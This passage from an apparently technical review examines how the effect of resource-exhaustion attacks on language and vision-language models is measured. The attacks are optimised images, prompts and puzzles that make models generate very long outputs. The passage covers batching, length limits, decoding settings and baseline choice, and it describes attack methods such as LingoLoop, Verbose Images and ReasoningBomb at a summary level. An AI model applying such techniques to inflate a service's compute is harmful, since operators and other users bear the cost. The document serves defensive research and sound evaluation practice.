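The multipliers don't show how much the extra energy differs in joules. The attack's 450 additional tokens add 1,181 joules if the request runs alone, 84 on a full server and 11 on a server with a free slot. A single-request test would overestimate the extra energy by a factor of 14 for the full server and 105 for the one with a free slot.

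### The same request in a static batch

With static batching, a group of 16 ordinary requests takes 50 steps and 230 joules, or 14.4 joules per request as before. If one request is attacked, the group takes 500 steps. The other 15 requests finish after the first 50, but no new request can join until the attacked one ends. For the remaining 450 steps, the GPU therefore reads all the weights at each step to produce a single token, and the total rises to 1,411 joules.

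| Method, static batching | Ordinary request | Attacked request | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 14.4 J | 88 J | 6.1 |
| Share by output tokens | 14.4 J | 565 J | 39 |
| Marginal energy | 6.25 J | 1,188 J | 190 |

The marginal multiplier is now 19 times the length multiplier, because an ordinary request adds very little to a group that would run for 50 steps anyway, while the attacked one adds 450 steps by itself. The additional energy is 1,181 joules, the same as in the single-request test, so for static batching that test gives the right number of extra joules but a much smaller multiplier.

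Marginal energy understates the energy added by attacked requests when a group contains two of them. Removing either one saves only 17.5 joules because the other keeps the group running, while removing both saves 1,205 joules. The two marginal values add up to 35 joules, which leaves nearly all the extra energy unexplained.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared total among participants, avoids this. It averages the energy that a request adds over every order in which the requests could have joined. Luo, Wang and colleagues show that under static batching with a constant shared energy per step, each request is assigned the energy of its own work plus an equal part of the shared energy of every step in which it takes part. In the static example, a single attacked request is then assigned 1,196 joules, 83 times as much as an ordinary one. With two attacked requests,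 each is assigned 611 joules. Ordinary requests are still assigned 14.4 joules each, whereas dividing the energy by tokens would raise their share to 56 joules in the group with one attacked request.

### What measured batches show

The same research group tested these rules on real batches. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) served groups of eight requests on an A800 GPU, ran every possible subset of each group, and calculated the Shapley values from the measured energies. Each group used 8,532 joules on average when its requests ran one at a time and 1,989 joules in a static batch. With continuous batching and arrivals half a second apart, the average was 2,545 joules, more than in the static batch, probably because the requests overlapped for fewer steps.

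Dividing the energy among requests in proportion to their total tokens assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests, mainly because this rule counts input and output tokens equally. In one static batch, it assigned 2,528 joules to a request with 8,254 input tokens and 377 output tokens, while the request's Shapley value was 975 joules.

Counting an output token as five input tokens, as in typical commercial prices, doesn't solve the problem. Luo, Wang and colleagues give an example with eight requests to Qwen2.5-7B in a static batch on an H100. One request had 120 input and 14 output tokens, and another had 987 and 413. Neither was an attack, but their energy ratio shows how much the method matters:

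| Method | Short request | Long request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by weighted tokens | 14.2 J | 227.6 J | 16 |
| Share by energy when run alone | 11.4 J | 315.5 J | 28 |
| Shapley value | 7.6 J | 356.8 J | 47 |

For an attack that lengthens the output, both of the simpler rules would assign too much energy to short requests and too little to long ones.

Measuring marginal energy also requires control over output length. In the *JouleShare* experiments, the composition of the batch often changed the number of tokens a model generated, even with decoding that always selected the most probable token. A request's output had the same length in only a third of cases, and in the rest it varied by a median of 36 tokens and by up to 305. The difference in energy between two batches can therefore include the effect of other requests' outputs changing length. Luo, Wang and colleagues avoided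 this by fixing the number of tokens each request produced.

### Research libraries and serving software

Many attack papers run models in a general research library such as Hugging Face Transformers, while operators use vLLM or similar software. Verma compared the speed of Transformers and vLLM with Qwen3-8B on an H100. Transformers produced 24 tokens per second with one request at a time and 654 in batches of 32. vLLM produced 13,393 when it managed the batch itself.

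Verma did not measure energy in this comparison, but the GPU's idle and maximum power can be used to estimate the minimum difference in energy per token. An H100 draws about 69 watts when idle and at most 700. Even if it drew only idle power in the one-at-a-time Transformers test and full power in the vLLM test, each token in the Transformers test would have used at least 55 times as much energy.

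Much of this gap comes from batching. In a separate test with fixed batch sizes, vLLM produced 140 tokens per second with one request and 3,377 with 32, 5 to 6 times the speed of Transformers at the same batch size. The difference in energy may be smaller, because a GPU draws less power while it waits for slow software. This may explain why, with Verbose Images, each additional token took five times as long on MiniGPT-4 as on InstructBLIP but used only about three times the energy.

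Software can change the inflation multiplier because it can affect prefill and decode differently, whereas a uniform slowdown would cancel out. At the ratios Ruf and Detyniecki measured on an A100, 1,000 input tokens use as much energy as 1.2 output tokens under vLLM and 4.5 to 6.5 under Transformers. With an input of that size, an attack that lengthens a caption from 10 to 500 tokens would multiply energy use by about 45 under vLLM and 31 to 35 under Transformers. The same attack looks weaker under Transformers because the ordinary request uses more energy there.

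### Repeated inputs

Serving software often uses prefix caching, which keeps the KV cache of earlier inputs and reuses it when a new request begins with the same tokens. If an attacker sends the same image and prompt repeatedly, the server can skip most of the prefill after the first request. It still has to generate the long answer token by token, so caching removes little of the energy that the attack adds. If the attacker changes the image slightly each time, the server can reuse only the cache for what comes before the image, such as fixed instructions.

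The saving from prefix caching depends on how much of the input repeats. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced total energy by 5 to 25% in four groups of eight related text requests. Verma repeated a prefix of about 3,000 tokens across 40 queries, and the average time per query fell by a factor of 5.4 to 8.3. Neither study tested attack inputs.

Caching can distort the multiplier more than it changes the energy of the attacked request. In the continuous-batching example with a free place in the batch, the marginal multiplier was 2.8. If the attacker repeats one image while ordinary users send new ones, only the attacked request uses the cache and avoids the 5 joules of prefill, so the multiplier falls to 2.0. If a researcher repeats both the benign and the attacked input to get a stable energy reading, both requests avoid the prefill energy and the multiplier rises to 10.

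Caching can also change the output. Verma found that enabling it altered the generated text for 30 to 52% of prompts, depending on the model, even with random sampling turned off. Repeated runs may therefore differ from the first in output length as well as prefill energy. Yang and Armour clear the cache between benchmarks but keep it within each one, where repeated prefixes are part of the normal workload. To include prefill in every repeated measurement of a single image, a researcher would have to clear the cache before each run or switch caching off.

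## How the maximum-length setting limits the multiplier

Every output ends at the latest when it reaches the maximum number of tokens, so the length multiplier has a ceiling that no attack can exceed:

length multiplier ≤ maximum-length setting / benign output length

With a limit of 512 tokens, a model whose ordinary captions average 9 tokens can show a multiplier of at most about 57. If its ordinary captions average 80 tokens, the ceiling is 6.4. It rises in proportion to the limit:

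| Maximum-length setting | Ceiling, 9-token baseline | Ceiling, 80-token baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 57 | 6.4 |
| 1,024 | 114 | 12.8 |
| 4,096 | 455 | 51 |

An attack that keeps a model writing until the software stops it would reach every value in this table, so the same attack could be reported with a multiplier of 6.4 or 455.

The maximum-length setting also caps the energy multiplier. This cap is usually lower than the cap on the length multiplier because part of each request's energy doesn't depend on output length. For BLIP-2, this fixed part is about the energy of three decoding steps, so a 512-token limit and a 9-token baseline allow an energy multiplier of about (3 + 512) / (3 + 9), or 43.

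The maximum-length setting explains much of the difference between models' length multipliers in Verbose Images. The multiplier was 31.8 for BLIP and 7.1 for MiniGPT-4, but both models' captions under attack averaged about 62% of the 512-token limit. The multipliers differ because BLIP's ordinary captions average 10 tokens and MiniGPT-4's average 45.

### Limits in published attacks

Researchers choose very different limits. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which alters images so that vision-language models repeat themselves, uses a limit of 1,024 tokens. ThinkTrap (Li and colleagues), which searches for text prompts that cause long outputs, uses 4,096. The table gives the MS-COCO results for the two image attacks.

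| Attack | Limit | Benign output, by model | Ceiling | Measured multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images | 512 | 9–64 tokens | 8–58 | 2.2–31.8 |
| LingoLoop | 1,024 | 67–89 tokens | 12–15 | 7.3–15.3 |
| ThinkTrap | 4,096 | no benign baseline | – | lengths given as a share of the limit |

LingoLoop's largest multiplier is only half that of Verbose Images, although its maximum-length setting is twice as high and its outputs are much longer. The models tested with LingoLoop write longer captions for ordinary images, so no attack on them could have produced a multiplier above about 15 at this setting.

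Deployed services can allow much longer outputs. Li and colleagues describe a limit of 32,768 tokens as common for modern services, which would raise the maximum multiplier for a 9-token baseline to about 3,640.

A maximum-length setting protects a server only if it is very low. Li and colleagues repeated their test on four consumer GPUs with several limits. At 128 tokens, time to first token and generation speed stayed stable under attack. At 256 tokens, both got much worse, and at 1,024 the server behaved almost as it did with the test's usual limit of 32,768. Li and colleagues consider 128 tokens too short for a useful service.

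The limit's effect also depends on whether it counts the prompt. In Hugging Face Transformers, `max_new_tokens` counts only the output, while `max_length` also counts the prompt for most current language models. With a 300-token prompt, a `max_length` of 512 allows at most 212 output tokens.

The recorded lengths are worth checking against the limit. In Verbose Images, MiniGPT-4's captions for NICGSlowDown images have a mean length of 233 tokens and a standard deviation of 264. Lengths between 0 and 512 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 255, so either some outputs were longer than 512 tokens or one of the published numbers is wrong. The paper also includes a MiniGPT-4 output labeled as 552 tokens long.

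They tested BLIP-2 at four limits, and the results show how strongly the setting affects the multiplier:

| Limit | Original images | Verbose images | Length multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 tokens | 62 tokens | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| 256 | 8.2 tokens | 109 tokens | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| 512 | 8.8 tokens | 227 tokens | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| 1,024 | 8.2 tokens | 418 tokens | 51.1 | 42.0 |

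Gao and colleagues use this test to show that their attack outperforms older ones at every limit. But depending on the limit, they could have reported a multiplier of 8 or of 51 for the same model and method.

### When the limit cuts outputs short

If an output reaches the limit, its recorded length is a minimum for what the model would have written. Statisticians call such a value censored. Suppose one attack would make a model write 600 tokens and another 20,000. With a limit of 512, both outputs are recorded as 512 tokens, so the attacks look equally strong.

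In Fu and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with its usual settings, verbose images produced 328 tokens on average and LingoLoop images produced 1,024, the maximum. The researchers then prevented the model from using any pair of consecutive tokens twice, a common measure against repetition. Both attacks now averaged exactly 1,024 tokens, which means every output reached the limit. Ordinary captions also grew, from 68 to 207 tokens, so LingoLoop's multiplier fell from 15 to 5 even though its outputs were as long as before.

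Fu and colleagues took the images they had made with a limit of 2,048 tokens and ran them again at higher limits to see how long the outputs would have become. The table combines these runs with their tests at lower limits. Outputs for ordinary images averaged 68 tokens at every limit.

| Limit | Verbose images | LingoLoop images | LingoLoop relative to verbose images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 179 | 256 | 1.4 |
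| 512 | 252 | 512 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 328 | 1,024 | 3.1 |
| 2,048 | 635 | 2,048 | 3.2 |
| 8K | 1,618 | 7,246 | 4.5 |
| 16K | 2,658 | 13,163 | 5.0 |
| 32K | 4,668 | 23,845 | 5.1 |

LingoLoop looks only slightly stronger than Verbose Images when the maximum length is 256 tokens, but five times as strong when the limit is 32K. Between those two limits, LingoLoop's multiplier relative to ordinary images rises from 3.8 to 352. The LingoLoop paper's headline figure of 367 comes from the same test on ImageNet at the 32K limit.

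Results at two limits also allow an estimate of how many outputs the lower limit cut off. Between the two limits, only outputs that are still running add tokens to the mean, so their average share over that stretch is

(mean at higher limit − mean at lower limit) / (higher limit − lower limit)

Between 16K and 32K (16,384 and 32,768 tokens), this gives 65% for LingoLoop and 12% for verbose images. The share of outputs still running can only fall as the length increases, so at least these shares were still running at 16K. Many LingoLoop outputs probably also reached the 32K limit, in which case even 352 understates how long the model would have continued.

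For BLIP-2, the same calculation between 512 and 1,024 tokens gives 37%. This suggests that the limit cut off more than a third of BLIP-2's verbose captions in the main experiments, a share that Gao and colleagues do not report. The estimate is rough, because the calculated share rises from 37% between 128 and 256 tokens to 46% between 256 and 512, which could not happen with identical images. Random variation could explain the rise, or the researchers may have made new images for each limit.

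A censored mean is still correct for an operator who uses the same limit, since the model never performs the steps beyond it. However, the mean is not a property of the attack itself and does not apply to a service with a different limit. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that whether an input that increases computation causes a failure at all depends partly on whether existing caps limit its effect.

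### What to report besides the mean

The most useful figure to add to a reported multiplier is the share of outputs that reached the length limit. Raising the limit would not change the mean if no outputs reached it. If all of them did, the multiplier equals the highest value the limit allows and shows only that the attack reached the limit.

Between these extremes, the effect of raising the limit depends on the distribution of lengths. A mean of 227 tokens could come from captions that are all about 227 tokens long, or from a set in which 43% reach 512 and the rest stop at the usual 9. Doubling the limit would nearly double the mean in the second case but leave it unchanged in the first. Gao and colleagues found that their captions were closer to the second pattern, with one peak at short lengths and another at long ones. Some short captions came from failed attacks, mostly on BLIP and BLIP-2.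 Others, mostly from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, were apologies for being unable to describe the image.

The median is a good supplement because censoring does not affect it as long as fewer than half of the outputs reach the limit. If more than half do, the median equals the limit, and the median without a limit would be at least that high. Results at several limits are better still, because they show whether the attack's effect levels off or keeps growing, and operators can look up the result closest to their own setting.

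### Length relative to the context window

Manu, Guo and colleagues proposed a benchmark with a different denominator in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025). Their over-generation factor is the output length divided by the model's context window, the number of tokens it can nominally handle at once. They also report stalls, outputs that reach the maximum-length setting without an EOS token. That setting was 16,384 tokens, four times the context window of most of the models.

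The two attacks tested need no access to the model's weights. One uses an evolutionary search to find prompts of three to seven tokens. The other trains a small network by reinforcement learning to write a prefix of up to 64 tokens. The table shows the second attack's results over 1,000 runs per model, with the length multiplier calculated from the mean lengths.

| Model | Output tokens, no prefix → attack | Over-generation factor | Stalls | Length multiplier |
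|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 → 11,061 | 0.66 → 2.70 | 2.3% → 46.0% | 4.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 → 8,342 | 0.36 → 2.04 | 0.2% → 28.7% | 5.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 → 3,113 | 0.82 → 1.52 | 1.8% → 0.3% | 1.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 → 2,055 | 0.09 → 0.50 | 0% → 0% | 5.6 |

The evolutionary search worked well only on Phi-3-mini, where its prompts reached a mean factor of 1.39, compared with 0.51 for random short prompts and 0.27 for ordinary instructions. On DeepSeek-Coder-7B, its mean factor was 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 for random short prompts, although Manu and colleagues write that the search beat all the simpler methods on every model.

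The benchmark improves on a plain multiplier in two ways. Its stall rate shows how much censoring there was, and its over-generation factor doesn't depend on the choice of benign inputs, because it is measured against the model's context window, which is fixed. But the factor is also censored, since it can't exceed 4 for a model whose limit is four context windows. Because 46% of Phi-3-mini's outputs stalled, its mean factor of 2.70 is a lower bound. For models with this limit, the share of outputs with a factor of at least 4, which the paper also reports, is the same as the stall rate.

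Because its denominator is fixed, the factor also doesn't show how much an attack changes a model's normal behaviour. Manu and colleagues call Llama-2-13B-chat comparatively robust because its factor reached only 0.50, yet its outputs became 5.6 times as long, the same increase as for Llama-2-7B. The factor also depends heavily on the size of the context window. Phi-3-mini's 11,061 tokens would give a factor of 0.08 on a model with a window of 131,072 tokens, although the server would still perform all 11,061 decoding steps. If a service counts prompt and output together and stops at the context window, the factor cannot exceed 1.

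### Greedy decoding and random sampling

How a model selects tokens affects how often an output reaches the limit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the more probable tokens.

Suppose an attack reduces the probability of the EOS token to 0.1% at every step. A model with greedy decoding never selects it, so every output reaches the limit. A model that samples from all tokens would stop after 1,000 tokens on average if there were no limit. About 60% of its outputs reach a limit of 512 tokens, 36% reach 1,024 and 2% reach 4,096. Greedy decoding and sampling therefore give fairly similar mean lengths at the lowest limit (512 and 401 tokens), but differ by a factor of four at the highest (4,096 and 983).

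Many systems sample only from the more probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a set total, such as 90%. Both usually exclude an EOS token with a probability of 0.1%, so in this example they behave more like greedy decoding.

Gao and colleagues compared four methods on BLIP-2 with a limit of 512 tokens:

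| Decoding method | Original images | Verbose images | Length multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.2 tokens | 324 tokens | 40 | 37 |
| Beam search, five candidates | 9.5 tokens | 437 tokens | 46 | 36 |
| Top-k sampling, 10 tokens | 8.2 tokens | 293 tokens | 36 | 25 |
| Nucleus sampling, 90% | 8.8 tokens | 227 tokens | 26 | 20 |

The main experiments used nucleus sampling, which gave the smallest multipliers. The decoding method can determine whether an attack appears to work. Sponge examples made BLIP-2's captions 2.6 times as long with nucleus sampling, but at most 5% longer with the other three methods.

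The effect of temperature is less consistent. Li and colleagues found that ThinkTrap's prompts produced longer outputs as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.7. They had optimised the prompts at 1.0, which may have favoured prompts that work with random sampling. In Fu and colleagues' tests, verbose images produced 310 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, 288 at 0.7 and 437 at 1.0.

LingoLoop's outputs stayed between 1,007 and 1,011 tokens at these temperatures, just below the limit of 1,024. Its multiplier varied between 12 and 16 because ordinary captions averaged 63 tokens at temperature 0.7 and 81 at 1.0. When nearly all attacked outputs reach the limit, changes in the multiplier come almost entirely from the length of ordinary outputs. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring benign and adversarial inputs with the same decoding settings.

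Random sampling also adds variation between runs. Greedy decoding should give the same output each time, apart from small numerical effects of batching and caching. With sampling, one run might stop after a sentence and the next might reach the limit. Gao and colleagues averaged over three runs and Li and colleagues over five. Manu and colleagues ran each prompt from their evolutionary search ten times and found that a small group of prompts caused most of the stalls.

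However, more runs can't replace more inputs. BLIP-2's verbose captions had a mean length of 227 tokens and a standard deviation of 171, compared with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 for ordinary captions. If this variation is between images, the mean over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 5 tokens. With 100 images, the number Fu and colleagues used to test different limits, the standard error would be about 17 tokens, however many times they ran each image.

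## Choosing the baseline and averaging the results

The best-known length multiplier for Verbose Images, 7.87, is an average over four models whose individual multipliers range from 2.2 to 31.8. Gao and colleagues could have reported 16.7 or 10.6 from the same measurements, because the result depends on how researchers average the data and which ordinary input they use as the baseline.

### Three averages from one table

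The 7.87 is the mean output length under attack divided by the mean output length for the original images on MS-COCO:

attacked: (318.7 + 226.7 + 140.4 + 321.4) / 4 = 251.8 tokens

original: (10.0 + 8.8 + 63.8 + 45.3) / 4 = 32.0 tokens

ratio of the means: 251.8 / 32.0 = 7.87

The alternative is to calculate a multiplier for each model first and then average the four multipliers:

arithmetic mean: (31.8 + 25.7 + 2.2 + 7.1) / 4 = 16.7

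geometric mean: (31.8 × 25.7 × 2.2 × 7.1)<sup>1/4</sup> = 10.6

The same three calculations work for energy:

| Average | Length | Energy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the means | 7.87 | 6.2 | How much does the total grow if every model receives the same number of attacked images? |
| Arithmetic mean of the multipliers | 16.7 | 17.8 | What is the expected multiplier for a model picked at random from the four? |
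| Geometric mean of the multipliers | 10.6 | 10.3 | Which single factor, applied to all four models, gives the same product? |

The ratio of the means weights each model's multiplier by its ordinary output. InstructBLIP writes half of the ordinary tokens, so its multiplier of 2.2 gets half of the weight. BLIP and BLIP-2, which have the largest multipliers, together get 15%. For energy, MiniGPT-4 alone gets 65% of the weight.

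The arithmetic mean of the multipliers gives each model the same weight, but a few large values can dominate it. If an input doubles one model's output and halves another's, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests growth, while the geometric mean is 1. The geometric mean therefore better represents a typical multiplier, though the ratio of the means is more useful for estimating total load.

The same choice arises within a single model, where a researcher can either average the multipliers of individual images or divide the mean attacked length by the mean original length. If the attacked length doesn't depend on the original length, the first method gives a larger result, by a fraction of about (standard deviation / mean)², using the standard deviation and mean of the original lengths. Ni and colleagues report that ordinary MS-COCO captions from BLIP-2 have a mean of 8.4 words and a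 standard deviation of 2.2, which makes the difference about 7%. For MiniGPT-4, the mean is 52.6 words and the standard deviation is 37.1, so the difference is roughly 50%, although the approximation is poor for such a wide spread.

An average can be impossible to check if the paper doesn't say how it was calculated. Ni and colleagues report an average length multiplier of 5.95 for their attack on image and prompt, over five models and two datasets, but don't explain how they averaged. Three methods applied to their main results all give higher figures: 6.3 for the ratio of the means, 8.1 for the geometric mean and 13.8 for the arithmetic mean.

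### A matched baseline

Gu and colleagues propose a general definition of the multiplier, which they call the amplification factor. For any quantity *M*, such as tokens, seconds or joules, it is

*M*(attacked input) / median of *M* over a matched set of benign inputs

The benign inputs have to run on the same model and hardware, with the same decoding settings, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They should also resemble the attacked input in task type and usual output length. If the attacker started from a specific benign input, as with a verbose image, the energy or latency measured on that input replaces the median in the denominator.

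The median keeps a few long answers from distorting the baseline. If five benign answers have 10, 10, 10, 10 and 460 tokens, their mean is 100 and their median is 10. An attacked output of 500 tokens has a multiplier of 5 against the mean and 50 against the median. The median describes the usual request better, but it gives little weight to long answers, which can account for most of the server's ordinary work.

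Gu and colleagues add three rules, which they say published work often breaks.

Researchers should never match benign requests to adversarial ones on a quantity that the attack changes. If an altered photograph lengthens a caption from 10 to 300 tokens, and a researcher compares it with benign requests that also produce about 300 tokens, the multiplier will be about 1, however strong the attack. The researcher should instead match on the original caption's 10 tokens, or choose a range of benign lengths before running the attack.

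The second rule is not to count repeated timings of one input as independent samples, since more runs can't replace more inputs. Suppose a researcher times 10 images 100 times each, and output length has a standard deviation of 176 words between images, as Ni and colleagues found for verbose images on BLIP-2. The standard error of the mean length is at least 176/√10, or 56 words, but treating all 1,000 timings as independent would give only 5.6 words. In a test of a shared server, the independent unit is the whole run, because one long request can delay hundreds of later ones. Ni and colleagues' queue tests used 5,000 measured requests and three sets of arrival times, so they provide three independent samples per setting.

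The third rule is that a ratio to a fixed reference is not a paired ratio. Take three images:

| Image | Original caption | Attacked caption | Ratio to the median original (10) | Paired ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 tokens | 50 tokens | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 20 | 20 |
| C | 40 tokens | 200 tokens | 20 | 5 |

The attack made only image B's caption 20 times as long, though a researcher might conclude from the fourth column that it did so for two of the three captions. The fixed reference is a legitimate baseline, but it doesn't measure how much the attack lengthened each caption.

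### Control inputs

A control input shares some feature with the adversarial input but lacks the attacker's optimisation. For altered images, the usual control is the original image with random noise added, at the same maximum strength as the attack's changes. If noise lengthened captions as much as the attack did, the optimisation would be unnecessary.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, noise changed the average caption length by at most 8% in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was MiniGPT-4 on ImageNet, where captions became 17% longer and latency rose by 21%. Ni and colleagues found no such increase for the same model and dataset, but they found an 11% increase on MS-COCO. This inconsistency suggests that the increases came more from variation between runs than from the noise. Either way, a multiplier of 1.2 in such a test would be weak evidence of an attack.

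Noisy images can also expose a faulty baseline. In Ni and colleagues' BLIP-2 results on ImageNet, the energy figures are uncertain, as the latencies are. Their attack used 33 times as much energy as the original images and 44 times as much as the noisy ones, even though the noisy images led to slightly longer captions than the originals.

An attack that also rewrites the prompt needs a second control, because a longer prompt alone could lengthen the answer. Ni and colleagues allow the attacker a prompt of up to 200 words, while their ordinary prompts are a short question or nothing. Their control is a neutral prompt of similar length that asks for a plain, factual description. This prompt raised energy by up to 2.04 times and latency by up to 2.40 times, both on BLIP-2 with MS-COCO. The table shows energy ratios for all five models on that dataset.

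| Model | Neutral prompt relative to ordinary | Attack relative to ordinary | Attack relative to neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.04 | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.33 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1.42 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.90 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1.98 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Prompt length therefore doesn't explain the attack, but it contributes to the multiplier in four of the five models. On MiniGPT-4, using the neutral prompt instead of the ordinary one as the baseline halves the multiplier.

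The control also sets a low baseline. The neutral prompt tells the model that "a simple account of the scene is enough", which discourages long answers. Many legitimate users ask for as much detail as possible, and their requests would raise the baseline. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the prompt to control for length, not to elicit a long answer.

They also tested the two halves of the attack separately. On BLIP-2, the altered image alone multiplied energy by 11, the optimised prompt alone by 20, and both together by 34.5. Adding the image to an optimised prompt raised energy by a further 71%, which is more informative about the image's effect than the headline figure.

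### One attack, many denominators

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause reasoning models to produce very long outputs. They tested ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with three limits on the length of the puzzle. The version with a 256-token limit produced the most output, 18,759 tokens on average. Its multiplier depends on the denominator:

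| Denominator | Tokens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own prompt | 181 | 104 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 1,158 | 16.2 |
| SimpleBench, everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 | 4.4 |
| Average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench | 2,713 | 6.9 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 11,926 | 1.57 |
| Puzzles from the same generator before reinforcement learning | 12,201 | 1.54 |

According to the abstract, the attack produces 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries. This matches the average across two benign sets that differ almost fourfold in output length, so a service with mostly factual questions would see a much larger increase than one with mostly reasoning questions. The last row shows only how much reinforcement learning improved the puzzles, and most of the extra length comes from asking a hard puzzle, even without that training.

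The abstract also gives a ratio of 286.7, the output length divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Gu and colleagues point out that this isn't an amplification factor in their sense, because the denominator doesn't measure the resources used by a benign input. Ordinary inputs can also have high ratios, and the AIME problems reach 97. The 286.7 comes from the version with a 128-token limit, whose prompts average 60 tokens, while the abstract's figure of 18,759 output tokens comes from the 256-token version. For the shorter version, Liu and colleagues also give 302, the mean of the ten models' separate ratios.

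Prompt length is a useful denominator if the attacker pays for, or is limited by, the tokens sent. Liu and colleagues argue that services mostly limit the number of requests. Under such a limit, the 256-token version does more damage because it produces 10% more output per request. Its ratio of output to prompt is only about a third as high.

Other results use the attacker's effort as the denominator. DeepSloth attacks image classifiers that stop early on easy images and send hard ones from a small device to the cloud. According to Gu and colleagues, its headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times is the added latency divided by the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends on each image. Relative to benign latency, the slowdown is about 22 times on one dataset (from 0.5 to 11 milliseconds) and 1.5 times on the other (from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds).

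The attacker's effort also matters. Ni and colleagues measured the energy needed to construct their attacks, which averages 53 kilojoules per BLIP-2 input across their two datasets. Each use of that input adds about 2.4 kilojoules to the victim's energy use, so the attacker has to send it about 22 times before the victim's extra energy exceeds the attacker's. For LLaVA-NeXT, the number is 120. Gu and colleagues recommend counting only the victim's additional resource use, as this calculation does, and also counting the attacker's failed attempts.

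### Keeping the costliest candidate

Ni and colleagues' attack adjusts the image and prompt 200 times. It runs the model and estimates the energy after each adjustment, and at the end it keeps the candidate with the highest estimate. That estimate depends on chance as well as on the attack's strength, because the energy reading is noisy and random sampling can produce an unusually long answer.

Suppose all 200 candidates use 1,000 joules on average, and single measurements vary with a standard deviation of 100 joules. The highest of the 200 measurements will be about 1,275 joules. Reporting it would exaggerate the energy by 27%, even though no candidate is better than the others. Measuring the winner again, as Ni and colleagues do, gives 1,000 joules on average, because the random error in the new measurement is independent of the selection.

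Another of their experiments suggests that the exact ranking means little. When they continued from a random one of the top three candidates at the halfway point, instead of the best one, final energy rose by 0.8% on Qwen2.5-VL and fell by 2.2% on BLIP-2.

Measuring again removes the bias in the selected candidate's measured energy, but the comparison between attacks is still uneven because only Ni and colleagues' attack included this selection step. Some of its advantage over Verbose Images may therefore come from choosing among 200 measured candidates, which an attacker could also do with the older method.

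### What a mean can hide

Ni and colleagues also tested whether inputs built on open models lengthen the output of models hosted by their providers. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with 500 pairs of clean and attacked requests for each. They submitted every pair three times and averaged each pair's results over the three runs.

| Hosted model | Median length multiplier | Pairs above 1.2 |
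|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.07 | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.12 | 24.2% |

A mean would have been much less informative. For Gemini, 94 of the 500 pairs had a multiplier above 1.2. Suppose the other 406 all had a multiplier of 1.07. The overall mean would be 1.11 if the 94 had a multiplier of 1.3, and 1.81 if they had a multiplier of 5. A mean of 1.81 suggests that a typical answer nearly doubled, but the median is 1.07 in both cases. An operator planning capacity needs the mean, because the rare long answers use significant GPU time, but only the median and the share above a threshold show how often the attack works.

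Some of the pairs above 1.2 may be due to chance. Suppose answers to the same request vary in length with a standard deviation of 20%. If both halves of each pair were the same clean request, each averaged over three submissions, about one pair in eight would still exceed 1.2. Chance alone wouldn't move the median away from 1, but a longer prompt could. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the neutral prompt alone lengthened answers by 28% on MS-COCO and 41% on ImageNet, both more than the 12% median increase on the hosted 72-billion-parameter version. The hosted results are therefore weak evidence that the optimised image and prompt transfer to these services.

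### When to report the absolute increase

A ratio is undefined when the benign value is zero, such as when a model normally writes nothing for a certain kind of input. Some researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to both values, but the result then depends on the constant. If an attack raises the output from 0 to 50 tokens, adding 1 to both values gives a multiplier of 51, and adding 0.01 gives 5,001. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change instead, and stating the denominator whenever it is very small.

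Absolute increases are also better for comparing the damage to different models, as with BLIP and MiniGPT-4 in Verbose Images. On MS-COCO, Ni and colleagues' attack likewise added 2,257 joules per request on BLIP-2 and 4,942 on LLaVA-NeXT, although its energy multiplier was far larger on BLIP-2. For their server tests, they report the additional GPU time per 1,000 attack requests:

additional GPU-hours = 1,000 × (attacked − ordinary service time in seconds) / 3,600

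This was 4.9 GPU-hours for BLIP-2 and 6.6 for Qwen2.5-VL on MS-COCO, and 6.1 and 5.3 on ImageNet. The two models are close by this measure, although BLIP-2's latency multiplier is about eight to nine times as large. An operator can convert GPU-hours directly into money. The multiplier is more useful for estimating how many ordinary requests one attacked request displaces.

For missed deadlines, Gu and colleagues recommend the difference between the two rates as the default. If an attack raises the share of late responses from 0.1% to 2%, the ratio is 20, but only 19 more responses per 1,000 are late. An increase from 10% to 60% has a ratio of 6 and makes 500 more responses per 1,000 late.

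Publishing the underlying values also lets readers correct a ratio. Groundswell, an attack on object detectors, floods the step that removes duplicate detections. The paper's text reports a more than 300-fold increase in candidate detections and about 250% more execution time. Gu and colleagues consulted the tabulated values, which show that candidates rose from 101 to about 19,000 and execution time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The correct multipliers are about 188 for candidates and 2.7 for time.

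## The same attack on different hardware and in different laboratories

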